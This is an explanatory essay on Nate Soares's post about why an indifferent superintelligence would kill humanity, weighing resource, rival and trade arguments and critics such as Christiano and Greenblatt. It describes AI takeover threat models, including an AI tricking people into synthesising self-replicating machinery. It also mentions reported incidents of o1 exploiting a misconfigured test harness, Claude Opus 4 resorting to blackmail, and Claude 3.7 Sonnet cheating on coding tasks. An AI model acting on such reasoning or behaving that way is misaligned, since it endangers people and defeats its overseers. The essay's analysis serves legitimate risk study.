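# Nate Soares's "But why would the AI kill us?": the argument, its use with newcomers, and its critics

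## What the post asks and what it assumes

*But why would the AI kill us?* is a short essay in dialogue form that Nate Soares posted in April 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the early debate about the dangers of advanced AI took place. Newcomers often ask why a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than all of humanity at planning, science and engineering, would kill people if it felt nothing for them, good or bad, and could just leave them alone. Soares answers that such an AI would have other uses for the things people live on, including sunlight, and no reason not to take them.

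Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of smarter-than-human AI. According to Clearer Thinking, a podcast that interviewed him, he has worked in the field for more than a decade and previously worked at Microsoft and Google. He and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Soares wrote the post partly in response to "We Don't Trade With Ants", an essay in which the researcher Katja Grace questioned a popular comparison between people facing advanced AI and ants facing people. He also disliked the versions of its argument he had seen other people make. He said nothing in the post was new, but he had been repeating it aloud a lot and wanted it in one place. When a commenter complained that he seemed to have thought little about whether an AI takeover would kill everyone, Soares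 agreed and said the post was meant to collect basics.

The argument covers less ground than the title suggests. An AI is *misaligned* when its goals differ from what its makers intended. A misaligned AI might hate people or be fond of them in some warped way, but Soares writes about an *indifferent* AI, one that gives no weight to whether people live or die. This indifference concerns only what the AI values for its own sake. The AI could still find people useful or dangerous, and several of Soares's answers deal with these possibilities.

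People could survive an *AI takeover*, in which misaligned AIs gain effectively all power over the world, but permanently lose control of their future. This outcome is usually called *disempowerment*. Soares argues that the AI would kill people, not just disempower them. In the comments, he said that replacing humanity with an optimised facsimile would not count as survival. He also saw no need for a caveat about exotic afterlives, such as aliens restoring the dead.

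### Where the line about atoms comes from

Soares begins his first answer with a well-known line of Yudkowsky's, that the AI feels neither hatred nor love for people but could put the atoms in their bodies to another use. The line comes from *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited for Oxford University Press. The line is older than the book. The draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006), is dated 31 August 2006, and the line appears in the ninth section of MIRI's Korean translation of that draft, *전세계적 위험에 인공지능이 미칠 수 있는 긍정적•부정적 영향*.

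In that section, the line comes at the end of an argument about speed. Yudkowsky imagines a mind running a million times faster than a human brain, so that a subjective year passes in 31 seconds, and asks how quickly it could get equally fast tools in the physical world. In his sketch, the AI works out how proteins fold and emails DNA sequences to laboratories that synthesise them to order. It then pays, threatens or tricks someone into mixing the vials that arrive. The resulting proteins form a crude molecular machine that takes instructions, perhaps as sound from a speaker attached to the beaker. That machine builds a better one, and the process repeats until it produces molecular nanotechnology, machinery that can rearrange matter at the scale of molecules.

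Yudkowsky guessed that all this might take about a week from the protein-folding step, and presented it as one route he could imagine, which a faster mind might improve on. An AI with such machinery could rework all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal, and people would die unless it specifically took account of the effects on them. The sentence about atoms comes after this argument about power. Soares quotes the sentence without the argument, which affects what his post can show.

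In the same chapter, Yudkowsky warns against a mistake he calls the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. Somebody concludes that the future will be full of cheesecakes the size of cities because a superintelligence could bake them, without asking whether it would want to. His first serious example is the inference from "a powerful AI could wipe out humanity" to "we should not build AI", which leaves out the step that the AI would decide to do it. Soares's post is best read as an attempt to supply that step by arguing that an AI indifferent to humans would still wipe them out if more matter and energy helped it achieve its goal.

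Yudkowsky later called this idea *instrumental convergence*, meaning that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as acquiring resources. He briefly defined it in a list of claims that Caplan (2016), an economist sceptical of the wider case, quoted and answered point by point. The example in that list is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. If it left a person alive, it would make fewer paperclips than it could have made by also using that person's atoms.

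The list also contains the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, but found the rest of the thesis too full of jargon to be sure whether he agreed with it. The thesis allows for an indifferent superintelligence but doesn't show that anybody is likely to build one.

### The argument, premise by premise

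The post presents a series of objections from an imagined sceptic, most of which Soares answers in a paragraph or two. The sceptic suggests that the AI has no particular reason to go out of its way to kill us; that Earth has so little energy compared with the rest of the universe that the AI could mine asteroids instead; that it might leave us be for some other reason; that humans do not kill all the cows; that plenty of horses are still around because people like them; and that the AI will probably care about us at least a tiny bit. Soares explained in the comments that he chose these objections because, in his experience, people who ask why the AI would kill us are wondering why it wouldn't just leave us alone, trade with us, or care about us in particular.

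Soares does not write the argument out formally. As a list of premises, it looks like this:

1. The AI is indifferent to whether people live.
2. More matter and energy would serve its goals better.
3. It has the power to take them, whatever people do to resist.
4. Taking the resources that people depend on yields more than the taking costs.
5. If the AI left people alone, they might build a second superintelligence that could rival it.
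6. The AI could make something more useful to it than a human trading partner out of the matter in a human body.
7. Therefore the AI kills us.

After dealing with the asteroids, Soares says he has already given enough to reach the conclusion, provided that the AI's goals are orthogonal to ours and that more resources would help it achieve them. So the premises about indifference, a use for resources, power and a net gain are meant to suffice. He calls the answer "overdetermined" because the danger of a rival is an extra reason. The premise about trade removes a motive to spare people, that they might be worth more alive, without adding a motive to kill them.

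Whether more resources would help an AI depends on its goal. An AI whose goal was to finish one small job and stop would have little use for a second galaxy. For an AI whose goal has no natural stopping point, the relevant quantity is the *reachable resources*, meaning all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever get to. Forum writers call this the "cosmic endowment". It shrinks over time because the expansion of the universe carries galaxies beyond the reach of any probe. Soares uses this to argue that even a little extra energy early on is worth having, since a faster start would let the AI reach more galaxies. His argument applies if more resources would help the AI, and he does not try to prove that they would for every goal. One commenter questioned this point, asking why an AI would want anything unless humans had given it a goal.

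The net-gain premise depends on whether the biosphere contains more energy than an indifferent AI would use to extract it. Most people hear the asteroid objection as a comparison between Earth and the rest of the universe, in which Earth is negligible. Soares says this is the wrong comparison because the AI can harvest both. The AI could also kill people without touching them, by building a *Dyson sphere*, a shell or swarm of collectors around the Sun that captures nearly all its light, which would cause Earth to freeze.

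A little notation shows how much work indifference does here. Let *g* be the AI's net gain from taking the sunlight, land and living matter that people need, and *d* the loss it expects from a rival that free people might build. Let *t* be how much more useful people are to it alive than anything it could make from their bodies, and *w* the weight it puts on their living, for its own sake. If its only options are to take everything or to spare people, it spares them when

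*w* + *t* > *g* + *d*.

Soares's premises make *g* and *d* positive, put *t* at zero or below, and set *w* to exactly zero. The inequality then fails, however small *g* and *d* are. An indifferent AI would kill everyone for a gain of one part in a trillion, since nothing would offset that gain. But if *w* is above zero, the sizes of these quantities matter, and showing only that killing people brings *some* gain no longer settles the question. Most of the serious criticism of the post starts from its reliance on *w* being exactly zero.

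### The sentence Soares added

The argument is that an AI kills us if it is indifferent, powerful and able to use more resources. Neither the title nor the original opening stated these conditions, although the body of the post mentioned complete indifference in the reply about asteroids.

Commenters read the post as a claim about what would actually happen. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had been arguing with Soares over related posts, objected that an AI would give up so little by sparing people that even tiny preferences for or against human survival would outweigh the gain in resources. He called this the crux and said that the post did not address it. Soares replied that he had meant to present only the most basic argument, for people stuck on the basic point. Another commenter then asked whether talk of near-certain death misleads the public.

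Soares thought the discussion had gone off-topic and concluded that he had not been clear enough about which question he was answering. He added a sentence near the top of *But why would the AI kill us?* limiting it to an AI "truly indifferent to humanity (and sentient life more generally)". In a comment, he also acknowledged, "for the third time, with some exasperation", that the post's point alone is not enough to show that we will probably all die from AI. That argument also needs the claim that AI is unlikely to care about us at all.

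The new sentence describes only an AI that is indifferent to all sentient life and destroys all sentient life that originated on Earth. It doesn't cover an AI that cares about animals but not people, since such an AI might have reasons to keep a biosphere going. The commenter who had raised the worry about misleading people pointed out that, under this wording, an AI could still have practical reasons to spare people. An indifferent AI might keep some for trade or science, or because it was unsure how other powerful beings would react to humanity's destruction.

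Soares does believe the stronger claim. When the host of Clearer Thinking asked whether superhuman AI would kill us all, Soares said yes, if it is built soon with anything like modern methods and our present understanding. He bases that view on further arguments that he deliberately left out of the post.

### The two premises without a defence

Soares gives at least brief reasons for most of the premises in the list. He gives almost none for the premises that the AI has the power to take what it wants and that it does not care.

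One commenter called it an "unstated assumption" that an AI would be able to kill us. The commenter suggested that the first AI to try might well fail, so a world with an all-powerful AI might already have survived a failed attempt and learned from it. Another doubted that the molecular machinery in the usual stories is physically possible, however intelligent its designer. A third noted that Soares writes of "the AI" throughout, as though a single system would be in charge of the world, and thought this unlikely. Someone replied that several AIs could divide the universe among themselves and leave humanity out of the negotiations. The objector answered that AIs might trade with people too, and that it is not clear why they would find it easier to coordinate with one another than with people.

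Soares does not argue for the power premise in the post. His reply to Christiano indicates that he doubts there would be drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks single AIs could gain a decisive advantage fairly easily. Readers who accept the 2006 chapter, or a newer case for the same conclusion, can take the premise from there. The post offers nothing to readers who doubt it, because all its replies assume an AI already strong enough to do as it likes.

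Soares himself raises a doubt about the premise that the AI does not care, but says he will not argue against that doubt in depth. The AI might have *slight caring*, a willingness to spend some tiny share of its resources, such as a billionth or a trillionth, on keeping people alive. Soares says that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the whole problem of alignment, which is giving an AI the goals its makers intend. He means caring that persists "in the limit of capability, under reflection", after the AI has become as capable as it can and has thought its own goals through, so a friendly manner in today's chatbots would not settle the question.

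For his reasons, Soares refers readers to two search terms, the orthogonality thesis and the *fragility of value*. When a commenter suggested that language models had made the worry about fragility outdated, Soares replied that fragility is a separate claim from the *complexity* of human values. Complexity, he said, does not stop an AI from learning what people value, but it suggests that the AI will also learn many neighbouring concepts, such as what people think they want or what their present behaviour implies they want. Fragility is the further claim that if a superintelligence optimises for one of those neighbouring concepts instead, the future loses most of its worth.

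## Why an indifferent AI would kill people: resources, rivals and trade

### Resources

An indifferent AI can harvest Earth along with everything else, so it would have reason to harvest the *biosphere*, meaning all living things, as long as that yields more energy than it takes. Microbes deep underground might fail this test, because digging them up could take more energy than they contain, but forests, crops and people are easier to reach.

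Soares backs this up in *But why would the AI kill us?* by recalling that burning a square metre of biosphere gives about 10 times as much energy as collecting sunlight over the same area for a day. He was quoting from memory and had not checked the figure for years.

Published figures can be used to check this. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, drew on hundreds of studies to estimate that living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, uncertain by a factor of 1.7. Doubling the carbon gives the dry weight. *Practical and thermodynamic constraints on electromicrobially accelerated CO2 mineralization* equates 300 exajoules with about 20 billion tonnes of dry biomass, or 15 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram. *The energy balance over land and oceans* puts the average sunlight reaching the surface at 184 watts per square metre on land and about 185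 at sea, or 16 MJ per square metre per day.

| | Living carbon (billion tonnes) | Energy in living matter (MJ per m²) | A day's sunlight (MJ per m²) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 470 | 95 | 16 | 6 |
| Ocean | 6 | 0.5 | 16 | 0.03 |
| Whole Earth, including deep microbes | 550 | 32 | 16 | 2 |

Soares's figure is about five times too high for the planet as a whole and somewhat high for land. The land average includes deserts and ice, though, and a forest could well reach 10.

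His argument doesn't depend on the exact ratio. The biosphere holds about 1.7 × 10²² joules. Humanity uses about 12 trillion watts, according to *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, so burning every living thing would supply our present civilisation for about 44 years. An AI that still depended on human-scale industry might find that useful. But the Sun puts out 4 × 10²⁶ watts, so it takes only about 40 microseconds to emit as much energy as the biosphere contains. Human bodies make up about one ten-thousandth of the biosphere, so their energy equals roughly 5 nanoseconds of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky's line about atoms, taken literally, therefore gives an AI very little reason to want anyone dead.

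The Sun is a much bigger resource, and an AI that captured its energy with a Dyson sphere would kill everyone anyway. Christiano thought it more plausible that people would die because the by-products of very rapid industrialisation would wreck the climate. In both cases, people would die as a side effect unless the AI made some effort to keep them alive.

### What sparing people would cost

Christiano complained in his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* that Soares never said how much an AI would gain by killing people. He guessed that it would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, mostly by avoiding delay. An AI that expands as fast as it can will ruin the human habitat, so keeping Earth livable means expanding a little more slowly. Christiano guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. He thought that MIRI's views, which he found implausible,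 would imply hours or days. He considered the energy in the biosphere negligible by comparison.

The amount lost to a delay depends on how fast the reachable region of the universe shrinks. Ord estimates that a civilisation starting from Earth could affect about 20 billion galaxies, and that this region shrinks by about one part in 5 billion, or three galaxies, each year. A month's delay would therefore lose about one part in 60 billion, or a quarter of a galaxy. That is well inside Christiano's range, which corresponds to delays of two days to five years. The proportion is much the same for spacecraft travelling at any speed from 2% of the speed of light to light speed, but it depends on the expansion of the universe continuing to accelerate, as the standard model predicts.

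Christiano also seems to be right about the biosphere. If an AI had already covered Earth in solar collectors, they would take about two days to gather as much energy as the biosphere contains. Burning the biosphere would then bring the AI's expansion forward by at most two days, a gain of about one part in a trillion.

These losses are enormous in absolute terms. Ord puts the loss from delay at thousands of stars every second, and an AI that cared only about paperclips would have no reason to give up even one.

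Yudkowsky (2024) made a similar point about sunlight in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, replying to people who want to speed up AI development and argued that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, so an AI that left a gap in its Dyson sphere for us would lose that fraction of the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77, the same fraction of his $170 billion, which Arnault would not hand over just because he can afford it.

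Yudkowsky's fraction is a share of one star's output, so it isn't directly comparable to Christiano's. Ord counts at least 10²¹ stars within reach. The gap in the Dyson sphere would lose the AI less than one part in 10³⁰ of their combined output, and the month's delay would lose it far more.

Several commenters objected that Arnault is a bad example because he has given tens of millions of dollars to charity. One put the total at around $100 million, more than a million times the sum in the analogy. Anyone who predicted that such a rich man would spare something for the less fortunate would therefore have been right. Another commenter pointed out that Arnault couldn't afford to give $77 to everyone, whereas the AI would only have to spare one Earth. Humanity would also be asking to keep something it already has, which seems easier to grant than a gift. Others replied that an AI could spend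 its resources on countless things and that nothing distinguishes humanity from the rest.

In a later note, Yudkowsky said that he had meant only to reject the step from "the solar system is large" to "a superintelligence that doesn't care about us will leave us alone". Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted to, but whether he did would depend almost entirely on his wanting it and very little on his having $170 billion. Yudkowsky added that human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 billion watts for everybody. Scaled to Arnault's fortune, that would be about a thirtieth of a cent, so an AI that wanted to keep people alive wouldn't need a large solar system to do it.

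On this reading, the rejoinder does not refute Yudkowsky's argument. Arnault gives to charity because he cares about things other than his own wealth. A wholly indifferent AI would not pay even a thirtieth of a cent, let alone $77, so a low price would not save anyone.

But if sparing people would set an AI back by one part in 60 billion, it would have enough reason to do so if it cared about their survival even slightly more than that. It could also have a practical reason. Ord argues that waiting a year to set out for the stars is worthwhile if it improves the odds of success by one part in 5 billion. By the same reasoning, an AI should accept a month's delay if there were even a minute chance that living people would prove useful in some way it couldn't replace. But an equally slight wish to be rid of people would be enough to make it kill them.

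### Would it want all the sunlight?

These calculations assume an AI that can always use more energy. Soares takes that as given, but Yudkowsky offers some reasons to expect it, including a commercial one. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another.

He also argues that training AIs on hard problems teaches them to persist. His example is OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model. During a security test, the program o1 was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found a misconfigured part of the testing system, used it to launch a fresh copy of the program, and made that copy output the secret text it was meant to steal. Yudkowsky adds that a lazy AI might build a successor that isn't lazy. And if training gives an AI a hundred messy goals, only one has to be open-ended for the AI to want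 more energy.

A commenter pointed out that AlphaGo, which DeepMind trained to win but not to win by a large margin, often gives up points at the end of a game it is sure to win. So a very capable system can stop seeking more once it has enough, if its training doesn't reward getting more. This counts against any claim that all superintelligences would want the whole Sun, but Yudkowsky's argument requires only that one of them wants it and is strong enough to take it.

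### Rivals

Soares's second reason is that people might build a rival superintelligence, which would hold even if the AI needed nothing from Earth. *But why would the AI kill us?* claims that it would be easier for the AI to take people apart than to protect everything it owns from whatever they built next, or to watch everyone on Earth while they tried to evade the surveillance.

Carl Shulman, the commenter who had worried about misleading the public, replied that an AI that ran the world could assign several superintelligent police to each person, using energy that isn't large compared with what the person's body uses. If each person had ten guards, and each guard used 100 watts, as much as a human body, guarding 8 billion people would take 8 trillion watts, or about one part in 50 trillion of the Sun's output. The guards could use a thousand times as much power and still use less than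 the sunlight that reaches Earth provides. Christiano likewise thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make serious trouble from humans very unlikely with much less than a trillionth of its resources.

This seems right for an AI that has already won. Killing people might be easier than guarding them, as Soares says, but the extra effort is also tiny for such an AI, so one with any small reason to spare people could guard them instead.

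While an AI is still weak, however, it can't yet use the Sun's output, and it may be unable to monitor billions of people or to recover if they build a competitor. Killing people could then be its safest option, even if it would slightly prefer not to.

War between AIs would make a delay matter even more. Suppose two AIs control equal amounts of industry, both amounts double every month, and one AI loses a month because it is protecting people. From then on it has half as much industry as the other, so its share of the total falls from a half to a third. An AI without rivals would lose only one part in 60 billion from the same delay. The delay barely reduces the resources available in the universe as a whole, but the slower AI could lose the war.

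This is why Christiano considered conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. AIs at war might have to grab resources from people, or develop so fast that Earth became unlivable. The second cause was a weak AI killing many people during the takeover itself, perhaps by carrying out threats, or because it had no other way to be sure that people weren't dangerous. The third was an AI that had goals other than getting the most resources. It might want to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre, be too impatient to accept any delay, or dislike people.

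Christiano thought Soares's scenario, in which an AI doesn't care about people at all and kills them incidentally for their resources, was possible but less likely than any of these three. If Soares is right that one AI would quickly gain a decisive advantage, conflict becomes a less likely cause of death, and people's survival depends more on whether that AI is completely indifferent to them.

### Trade

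People sometimes argue that a superintelligence wouldn't trade with us because we don't trade with ants. In "We Don't Trade With Ants", Grace replied that ants could do plenty of useful work for people, such as cleaning places we can't reach, but we don't trade with them because we can't communicate with them. The comparison fails because people and AIs can talk to each other.

The sceptic in *But why would the AI kill us?* points out that people don't kill all the cows. Soares answers that we keep cows partly because we can't yet turn their parts into something more useful than a cow, and that their numbers may collapse once laboratories can grow meat. The number of horses fell dramatically after the car arrived, and the remaining ones survive because some people like them. Soares argues that an AI would likewise stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into better trading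 partners, or into drones that do the work without payment.

Economists expect trade even between very unequal partners because of David Ricardo's law of *comparative advantage*, which says that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia is faster at making both. It needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for each of those jobs. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

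The example assumes that the Sylvanians survive and keep their land. Suppose that the land and sunlight needed to keep one person alive could instead run a machine whose output is worth *m* to the AI, and that the person's work is worth *v*. Under Ricardo's law, people still have something to sell, so *v* can be above zero. But the AI is better off keeping the person only if *v* is greater than *m*, which the law doesn't guarantee. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work wasn't always worth the cost of their hay. Yudkowsky also points out that trading with Native Americans didn't always make Europeans richer than taking their land did.

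One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay thought that this left out what an AI would lose by using violence. The United States could easily conquer Costa Rica but has no good reason to, since it would gain even less than the little it would lose. People would fight back if an AI tried to take them apart, other AIs might stop trusting it, and it could get almost the same atoms elsewhere. It is therefore not enough to show that an AI would lose little by killing people, because it would also have to gain more than it lost.

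This is a good objection to the claim that an AI would kill people for their atoms, which the figures above suggest are worth next to nothing. It is a weaker objection to the claim that an AI would take their sunlight, because an AI building collectors around the Sun wouldn't have to attack anyone, although people would presumably try to stop it. Defenders of Yudkowsky's view replied that an AI with advanced nanotechnology could kill everyone at once and would lose almost nothing by using violence.

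The nanotechnology needed to turn a human body into a better trading partner may not be possible, as one of Soares's commenters objected. An AI without it could still build ordinary metal robots and run them on the land and power that people had been using, which is closer to what happened to horses. Soares's argument about trade therefore doesn't require nanotechnology, but an AI without it would find people harder to kill and would have more reason to bargain with them in the meantime.

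The objection that there may be many AIs also matters most here. People might then have several possible customers, and the AIs might keep a system of property rights that covered people too. The same critic of Yudkowsky's essay expected AIs to start out under existing law and thought they could simply get rich within it.

Another commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* also thought there could well be several competing groups of AIs, but expected them to cooperate in taking power from humans. Colonial powers fought each other constantly and still conquered the people whose land they wanted. Property rights would protect humans only if the AIs had some reason to extend those rights to them, such as a fear that an AI willing to rob humans would later rob weaker AIs. If the AIs couldn't agree, humans would face a war between them, which Christiano considered the most likely way for humans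 to die.

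## Whether an AI would care slightly, and what that does to the odds of survival

If sparing people takes only about one part in 60 billion of an AI's resources, a very weak preference for doing so could be enough to save them. Soares ends *But why would the AI kill us?*, though, by claiming that even that preference is almost as hard to achieve as alignment.

Although a little of something is usually easier to get than a lot, Soares thinks the hard part is getting an AI to care about the right thing at all, and to keep caring once it is far more capable than its makers. Engineers who could do that could probably also make the AI care more. The opposing view is that slight caring may arise without anyone aiming for it, as it seems to have done in humans.

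### Christiano's case for a little kindness

Christiano argued the opposite in a comment on another of Soares's posts. He defined "kindness" as helping whatever weak creatures already exist to get what they want, and measured it by the share of its resources an agent would spend on helping them. He thought humanity would spend much more than a millionth. As he had pointed out in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, a trillionth of humanity's resources is only about $100 a year, and people would pay far more than that to protect the environment or to respect gods they don't believe in.

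Anyone confident that an AI would use less than a trillionth of its resources on humans is predicting that it will be a million times less kind than the only intelligent species we know. Christiano hadn't seen a good argument for that prediction. Neither evolution nor AI training would select strongly against such slight kindness, because it uses almost no resources.

He also expected an AI's preferences to be messy, which gives kindness more chances to arise. Suppose an AI has 1,000 unrelated preferences and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being kind. The chance that at least one is kind is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the preferences all come from the same source, so that either all are kind or none are, the chance is still only 0.1%. The argument therefore holds only if the preferences are varied and largely independent, which is plausible for an AI trained on human writing but far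 from certain for a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to a series of accidents. Our ancestors needed to trade favours, for example, and used empathy to work out what other people would do. Christiano thought that a long list of causes made kindness look less like a fluke, because other minds would lack some of these causes but probably have others. AIs learn from human text, and their training rewards treating people well.

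Christiano found one argument against AI kindness compelling. Evolution shaped human motives while we were still fairly stupid, whereas developers keep training AIs as they get smarter, which could eventually remove any kindness. But this would happen only if kindness made the AI perform worse in training. He thought the chance of slight kindness could be 50% or somewhat lower, but not close to zero.

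### Pseudokindness

Soares renamed Christiano's idea "pseudokindness" because he thought the word "kindness" had too many other associations. He agreed that people might have an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences in precisely the right way, but he doubted that it would choose that way.

An AI that cared slightly about people's preferences could go by what they say they want, by what their behaviour suggests, or by what they would want if they knew more and had thought about it for longer. Soares thinks the last of these is a narrow target that an AI would probably miss. If the AI granted people wishes within a small budget, perhaps only the most careful people would use them without destroying themselves. If it wanted to satisfy a baby's preferences, it is unclear whether it would let the baby grow up and want different things.

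He also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. If we met a young alien species, he guessed, we would teach it the meaning of friendship instead of giving it what it wanted. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, makes a similar point. People who want to preserve nature might still edit out the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve people might want to edit the people too. Or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions.

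Christiano replied that most people trying to help a creature would stop and try something else if it hated the help. An AI doesn't need a theory of ideal reflection to find out that people would rather not die. Soares expected a subtler problem, in which people agree to each step but end up with an outcome they would never have chosen.

That could be a terrible future, but most of the people in it would be alive. Soares partly accepted this, which is a real concession on the question in his title. He had earlier said he wasn't sure he would give more than 90% probability to his view that people would end up dead, and the exchange moved him somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI would keep people alive but warp them.

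Oliver Habryka, another participant, raised the possibility that an AI might start out kind to existing creatures, think harder about what kindness means, and then see no reason to favour them over better creatures it could make. Christiano answered that the same reasoning would apply to humans, and he didn't expect people to lose 99% of their kindness by thinking for longer.

### A share of resources or a fixed price

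In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by Redwood Research in September 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated how many people would die after a takeover. He argued that a small motive to keep people alive would often be enough because doing so would take very few resources. One commenter objected that caring slightly about something doesn't mean devoting a slight share of your resources to it. If you value peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents, you buy only peaches rather than making 1% of your fruit apples.

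Suppose, as before, that sparing people means a month's delay, which loses the AI a sizeable fraction of a galaxy. An AI that puts a fixed value on humanity will spare it only if it values humanity more than the billions of stars it would lose, so it would have to care far more than slightly. An AI that sets aside a fixed share of whatever it owns would need to set aside only one part in 60 billion. The two AIs differ in whether *w*, the weight on people's survival, grows with the AI's wealth. If it doesn't, *g*, the gain from killing them, can exceed it in a large enough universe.

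Greenblatt replied that he meant the second kind of caring. He agreed that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would not keep people alive, but said that humans often care about other things. He thought even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The commenter still thought this kind of caring was a poor fit for AIs trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour leads to a reward.

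Greenblatt is probably right about people. But someone who refuses to kill in exchange for a galaxy seems to be following a rule against killing, rather than deciding how much of their resources to devote to kindness. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* suggested in 2023 that AIs trained on human culture might similarly learn to respect the boundaries of beings that already exist, without wanting to create more of them. An AI like that would leave people alone even if it wasn't particularly fond of them.

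### Evidence from language models

Another commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* asked why existing language models weren't significant evidence against Soares's view, since they seemed to care about people more than a little. Soares replied that a model can predict what a caring person would say without caring itself. He had never doubted that AIs would understand human values, only that they would act on them.

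The commenter answered that developers go on to train models to favour some kinds of text over others, and that a model which already understands kindness should be easier to train to be kind. Soares compared models to monkeys, which evolution made good at spreading their genes without giving them any concept of genetic fitness. The commenter replied that monkeys can't understand genetic fitness, whereas language models can understand human values. That difference makes training look more promising than evolution, but it doesn't settle which of the many things a model understands will become its goals.

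Researchers have since tried to measure models' preferences directly. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, fitted a scale of values to the answers, and used it to calculate how many lives in one country a model treated as equal to one life in another. OpenAI's GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. Presumably no one at OpenAI wanted this ranking, so the result gives some support to Soares's worry that training produces near misses.

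*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) tested whether such values stay the same when a model does different tasks. Five models compared 50 outcomes, either with no context or while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. The broad ranking barely changed, but for a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across these conditions was 2.47 times the lowest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, for two when writing a video script, and for none in the other conditions.

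A factor of 2.47 hardly matters to Christiano's argument, which requires the AI to devote only a billionth or a trillionth of its resources to humans. The larger problem is that these experiments measure choices about imaginary deaths, while Soares's claim is about what a far more capable AI would do after thinking through its goals. If a model's values depend on what it is writing, it may not have a settled preference that could survive such thinking.

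In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) dispute Soares and Yudkowsky's whole account of AI motives. Soares and Yudkowsky predict that training will give AIs "alien drives", and their evidence includes Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks, and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that these behaviors look distinctly human. They also dispute the comparison between AI training and evolution, because evolution can adjust only the genome, while training adjusts the network itself, much as learning adjusts a brain. They argue that learning can reliably instill values, as when a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest comes to condemn it too.

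Barnett and colleagues mainly object that no behaviour could count as evidence against the theory. Soares and Yudkowsky treat bad behaviour as evidence for it, but dismiss friendly behaviour because developers trained the models to seem friendly. By that reasoning, the critics say, a coworker who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

The cookie comparison is unfair in one respect, because nobody spent months training your colleague to look generous. If a model would sound kind whether or not it cared, its kind words are weak evidence that it does. Its behaviour in situations its developers never trained it for is better evidence, and Barnett and colleagues have a point that millions of people put models in such situations every day and rarely, if ever, catch them plotting to kill everyone. If AI motives are human-like, Christiano's comparison with human kindness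 also becomes much stronger, although humans are capable of blackmail and worse.

### Payment from aliens and other civilisations

An AI that cared nothing for people might still expect to meet aliens who would have liked humanity to survive. It might then keep some people, or recordings of their brains, to sell to those aliens. Soares told Christiano that the sale of recorded brains was plausible.

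A stranger version relies on *acausal trade*, in which parties that can't communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces one proposal to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. Suppose a civilisation that has survived its own AIs runs simulations of AIs that have just taken over. Whenever a simulated AI gives up a planet to its makers, the civilisation gives that AI ten real planets. An AI that thinks it has a 50% chance of being in a simulation should give up the planet, since it expects to lose half a real planet and gain five.

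Soares doubts that the AI would put the odds that it is in a simulation anywhere near 50%. The civilisation would have to guess which AIs arise elsewhere, and there are so many possibilities that a real AI could be almost sure it wasn't one of the guesses. Defenders reply that the simulated AI doesn't have to resemble the real one, as long as neither can tell which it is. Soares also expects the civilisation to have better uses for its resources. And if humanity fails because alignment is too hard for civilisations like ours, few of our closest counterparts will survive to make the trade. He accepts that somebody out there may do something nice for us, but he regards this as charity from strangers, who might want only the recordings.

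Greenblatt takes these trades much more seriously. When a commenter asked where his hope for slight caring came from, he guessed 60% from trade and 40% from AIs being slightly nice.

### How many people would die

In his September 2025 estimate, Greenblatt assumes that misaligned AIs have taken over. He counts people as dead if an AI changes them into someone very different without their informed consent, or scans their brains and runs them as software in a way they would object to on reflection. He defines extinction as the takeover leading to everyone's death within 300 years.

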